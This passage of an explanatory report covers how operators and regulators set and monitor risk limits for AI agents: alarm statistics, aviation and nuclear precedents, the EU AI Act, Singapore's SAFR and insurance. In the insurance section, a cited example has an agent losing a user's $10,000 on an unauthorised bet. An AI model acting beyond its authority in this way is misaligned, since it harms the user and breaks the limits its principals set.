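Frequent checking produces false alarms too. If the company tests five kinds of action every month, with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm per test, it has a nearly 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses wider limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the operator checks. Its alarm goes off when the lower limit on the average risk since launch exceeds the upper limit on the original risk by more than a set tolerance.

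Their method also combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. Suppose a model flags 0.5% of 20,000 refunds as harmful. In a separate random sample of 1,000 refunds, the model flags 6 as harmful and reviewers find 8. The corrected estimate is 0.5% + (0.8% − 0.6%), or 0.7%. The correction removes the model's average bias, but it is imprecise with so few harmful cases.

An average since launch can hide a recent change. If the harm rate was 0.02% for 20 months and then rose to 0.4%, the average after one more month would be only about 0.04%. The company should therefore restart the average after every known change.

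### A first, irreversible harm

All these counts of harm stay at zero until somebody discovers the first case. At its limit of 0.004%, the company would expect 0.012 harmful cases in 300 changes of bank details. A single harmful change would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate is above the limit, but by then a customer may have lost $50,000, which a more sensitive alarm wouldn't have prevented.

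Near misses can give an earlier warning. Suppose staff phone the customer before each change takes effect, and this catches 99% of the harmful changes that pass the gate. The company can then still meet its limit if up to 0.4% of permitted changes are harmful before the call, instead of 0.004%. Testing this takes about 750 changes, or two and a half years of records, instead of 75,000 changes, or 250 years of records.

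That calculation depends on the 99%, which the company has to measure separately. It would also be wrong if a thief controlled the customer's phone. The thief would confirm the change on the call, and the company would record neither a harm nor a near miss until the customer noticed the missing money.

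## What laws, standards and insurers ask for

If the company's agent sends a customer's money to a thief, the customer may bear part of the loss, even though nobody asked them to accept the company's risk threshold. Airlines and power stations also put people at risk without asking each of them, but in those industries a regulator usually sets the limit on risk, often as a number.

### Aviation and nuclear targets

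*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists risk limits from several industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

European aviation guidance explains how regulators arrived at this number. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

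**1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour.**

The figure of 100 was arbitrary. But the method starts from the total risk, so it avoids the weakness of Farmer's limit line.

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft long enough to confirm such a low rate, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Design rules support this calculation by forbidding designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers must also report serious faults that appear in service, which can expose a wrong estimate.

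Developers of aviation software follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more checks for software whose failure would be more serious. Aviation guidance doesn't call for an estimate of how likely the software is to fail, so even the one-in-a-billion target is no precedent for assigning such a low failure probability to a language model.

British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. Above 1 in 10,000 per year the risk is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator typically has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

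ALARP can be stricter than the cost formula. Suppose a change of bank details has an expected loss of $1, and a $2 phone call to the customer would prevent all of it. Under the cost formula, the company should skip the call. Under ALARP, it would probably have to make the call, because the law allows a company to skip a precaution only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and twice the benefit is unlikely to qualify. Critics call ALARP vague and say it discourages innovation.

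American nuclear regulators use their safety goals to judge whether all plants need a new requirement, rather than applying them to each decision at a plant. An operator of agents could similarly use a risk target to design the gate's fixed rules, without estimating the risk of every action.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries rather than deriving them. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of this difference arises because the limits cover different activities. The strictest apply to fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, and a much looser one applies to the transport of dangerous goods in Britain.

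The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with almost no toxic risk could now carry more risk from debris. Similarly, if a company merges its agent's risk limits for refunds and changes to bank details, the agent can take more risk with bank details when refunds carry little. Customers whose bank details change may then be worse off.

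### What AI rules require

None of the AI rules in this table sets a numerical limit on the risk of an agent's action.

| Rule | What it governs | Status | Who first decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI systems | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models | Voluntary | The model's developer |
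| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | AI systems | Voluntary | The organisation |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | A financial institution's uses of AI | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 | The institution's board and managers |
| SAFR (Singapore) | Single actions | Voluntary | The financial institution |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal risk threshold. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until the "overall residual risk of the high-risk AI systems is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose beforehand. The article doesn't specify any values, so two providers could choose very different thresholds for the same kind of system.

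Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system that refers only some actions to a person could comply.

Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features are an exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although some police and border uses are exempt. This rule applies to single actions and needs no risk estimate. Its value depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. If each caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, two independent reviewers would catch about 25%.

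The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. An agent that handles refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company would have to set its own threshold anyway.

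The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risk acceptable. The tiers may include risk estimates but don't have to.

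The Act uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to pick out the models that need the most scrutiny. The cut-off is 10^25 operations. Osogami gives a common rule of thumb for estimating the figure:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.**

Parameters are the values that training adjusts in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

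The compute used to train a model stays the same whether the model answers one question or runs as an agent for a week. Osogami points out that much of an agent's planning ability comes from the computing it does while running. Limiting this computing would be difficult, because an agent can save its results and continue later, or share them with other agents, so it is unclear where one run ends. Koessler and colleagues want training compute to serve only as a first filter.

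The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework that organisations define their "risk tolerances", but offers little guidance on how to do so. In early 2026, NIST asked for public comments on how to secure agents and launched an initiative on standards for them. These efforts aimed to make agents secure and able to work together, not to set a limit on acceptable risk.

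### Singapore's rules for agents in finance

Singapore has addressed both AI systems as a whole and their individual actions. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines proposing that financial institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The ratings would cover the risk both before and after controls, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*.

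The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on October 7, 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that each institution's board and senior managers must set a clear risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take. If an outside supplier's AI can't meet it, the institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that service. Institutions must have their oversight, inventory and risk assessments ready by October 2027. The remaining requirements, which cover controls over the life of a system, are due by October 7, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

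The required effort depends on the possible harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails, while credit decisions need much stricter controls. Risk assessments must also account for how much autonomy the AI has. These requirements don't specify whether a bank's agent may send a particular payment.

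In July 2026, the regulator and a group of financial and technology companies published SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR checks each proposed action against the agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds. The action then goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for monitoring, waits for a person, or stops. A tamper-evident log records the rules applied and the result.

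The flag is useful because it produces evidence without delaying a customer. A bank could flag payments just below its threshold and later investigate a random sample to learn how often the riskiest permitted payments cause harm.

An institution can have the agent produce a record before each action, or put a gateway between an existing agent and the systems it uses. The gateway seems safer because it doesn't depend on the agent to report what it is about to do. Industry members have tried SAFR on payments, wealth management and messages to clients. Published examples include Mastercard, Visa and the insurer Manulife.

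SAFR lets financial institutions set their own numerical thresholds. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the aim as keeping agents within boundaries that the institutions define. A bank could therefore follow SAFR and still set a threshold that allows far too much risk.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much weight to give SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* advises firms to expect questions about it in inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape supervision. The regulator plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so its expectations could become stricter.

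Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published a general framework for AI agents that companies outside finance can use. It tells organisations to consider what an agent can do, whether its actions are reversible and how independently it works. They can then limit the agent's tools before it starts. An operator can answer these questions for an agent's first account closure without estimating a probability.

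Human review is expensive, which gives banks a reason to want fine-grained rules. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. At 75%, halving the reviews would cut that cost by more than a third. MongoDB sells software to companies that build agents, so it benefits from wider automation. But the executive accepts that a bank may need to keep even a reviewer who rarely intervenes, for accountability.

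### Capability thresholds in daily use

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, which limit a whole model's dangerous abilities. Risk thresholds are defined in terms of harm, so developers can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for developers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable.

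They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Few past incidents exist from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model could cause one. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Tests of what a model can do are less uncertain, so a company should use the risk threshold to help choose its capability threshold, and then base its decisions on the capability threshold.

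Suppose a regulator accepts an additional 0.1% chance per year of a major cyberattack. If 20 groups would each use the model in one attempt per year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.005 percentage points. The developer then has to decide, largely by judgement, what test score corresponds to an increase that small, so the capability threshold still carries much of the uncertainty it was meant to avoid. The advantage is that experts can debate that judgement once, before the developer has a finished model to sell.

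Events in 2026 support part of this argument. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It did not need to estimate the chance of an attack, which would have been very difficult.

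But the capability level was uncertain too. OpenAI took more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite rating of Critical, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities. The rating showed that Astra needed strong safeguards, but a capability threshold doesn't measure the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so it can't show whether they were strong enough.

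Anthropic's experience is less favourable to thresholds of either kind. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A limit set in advance prevents self-serving reasoning only if the company can't change the limit when it becomes a disadvantage. Koessler and colleagues had warned that each developer might behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to. They regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, and Anthropic's change is another reason to prefer regulators.

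The argument for capability thresholds depends on how poor the risk estimates are, so it is stronger for some of a gate's decisions than for others. The company has 20,000 refunds with known outcomes, so the gate can apply a risk threshold directly to refunds. For the first account closure, the company's risk estimate is no better than a model developer's estimate for a catastrophe. The gate can then use fixed conditions, such as "the action must be reversible", in the same way that developers use capability thresholds for models.

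### Insurance without a claims record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few of those claims involve agents. They can respond by excluding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion for other types of cover, including company directors' liability. A company's existing policy may therefore not cover its agent.

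Other insurers use tests to make up for the missing record. Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, has offered cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025. It evaluates a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay if performance later drops well below the tested level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with certification of agents against its own standard. These tests may be good at finding common errors, but they can't establish the rate of rare ones, so insurers also cap how much they will pay.

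A group of researchers has proposed the Agentic Risk Standard to protect individual transactions (Fortune, 2026). It borrows from insurance, clearinghouses and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed. In Fortune's example, a user asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses the money on an unauthorised bet. The standard is meant to settle who pays the user back. Compensating the user doesn't require anyone to have estimated the risk correctly beforehand.

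Insurers could still become a good source of risk estimates, because they lose money when their estimates are too low and they can combine the records of many clients. The company would need 250 years to build the clean record on bank details, but an insurer with 250 similar clients could collect it in one year. Insurers have also improved safety directly, as Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, did by inspecting the boilers it insured.

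Pooling works only if the clients' agents are similar enough to form one reference class, for example if every client phones a customer before changing that customer's details. If the agents all use the same language model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day. An insurer may avoid that risk or charge heavily for it, even when the average loss is small.

A premium is also a poor substitute for a risk estimate. Suppose an insurer charges the company $10,000 a year to cover 20,000 refunds, or 50 cents each. Based on its own record, the company expects to lose 10 cents per refund. The other 40 cents could reflect a danger that the company has missed, or just the insurer's costs, profit and caution.

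For very large losses, the premium can instead understate the risk. If an agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss, the expected annual loss is $100,000. An insurer that pays at most $1 million expects to pay only $10,000 a year, and has little reason to find out how much worse the harm could be. The company would learn more from the insurer's claims data than from the premium, if the insurer also recorded how many actions its clients' agents had taken.
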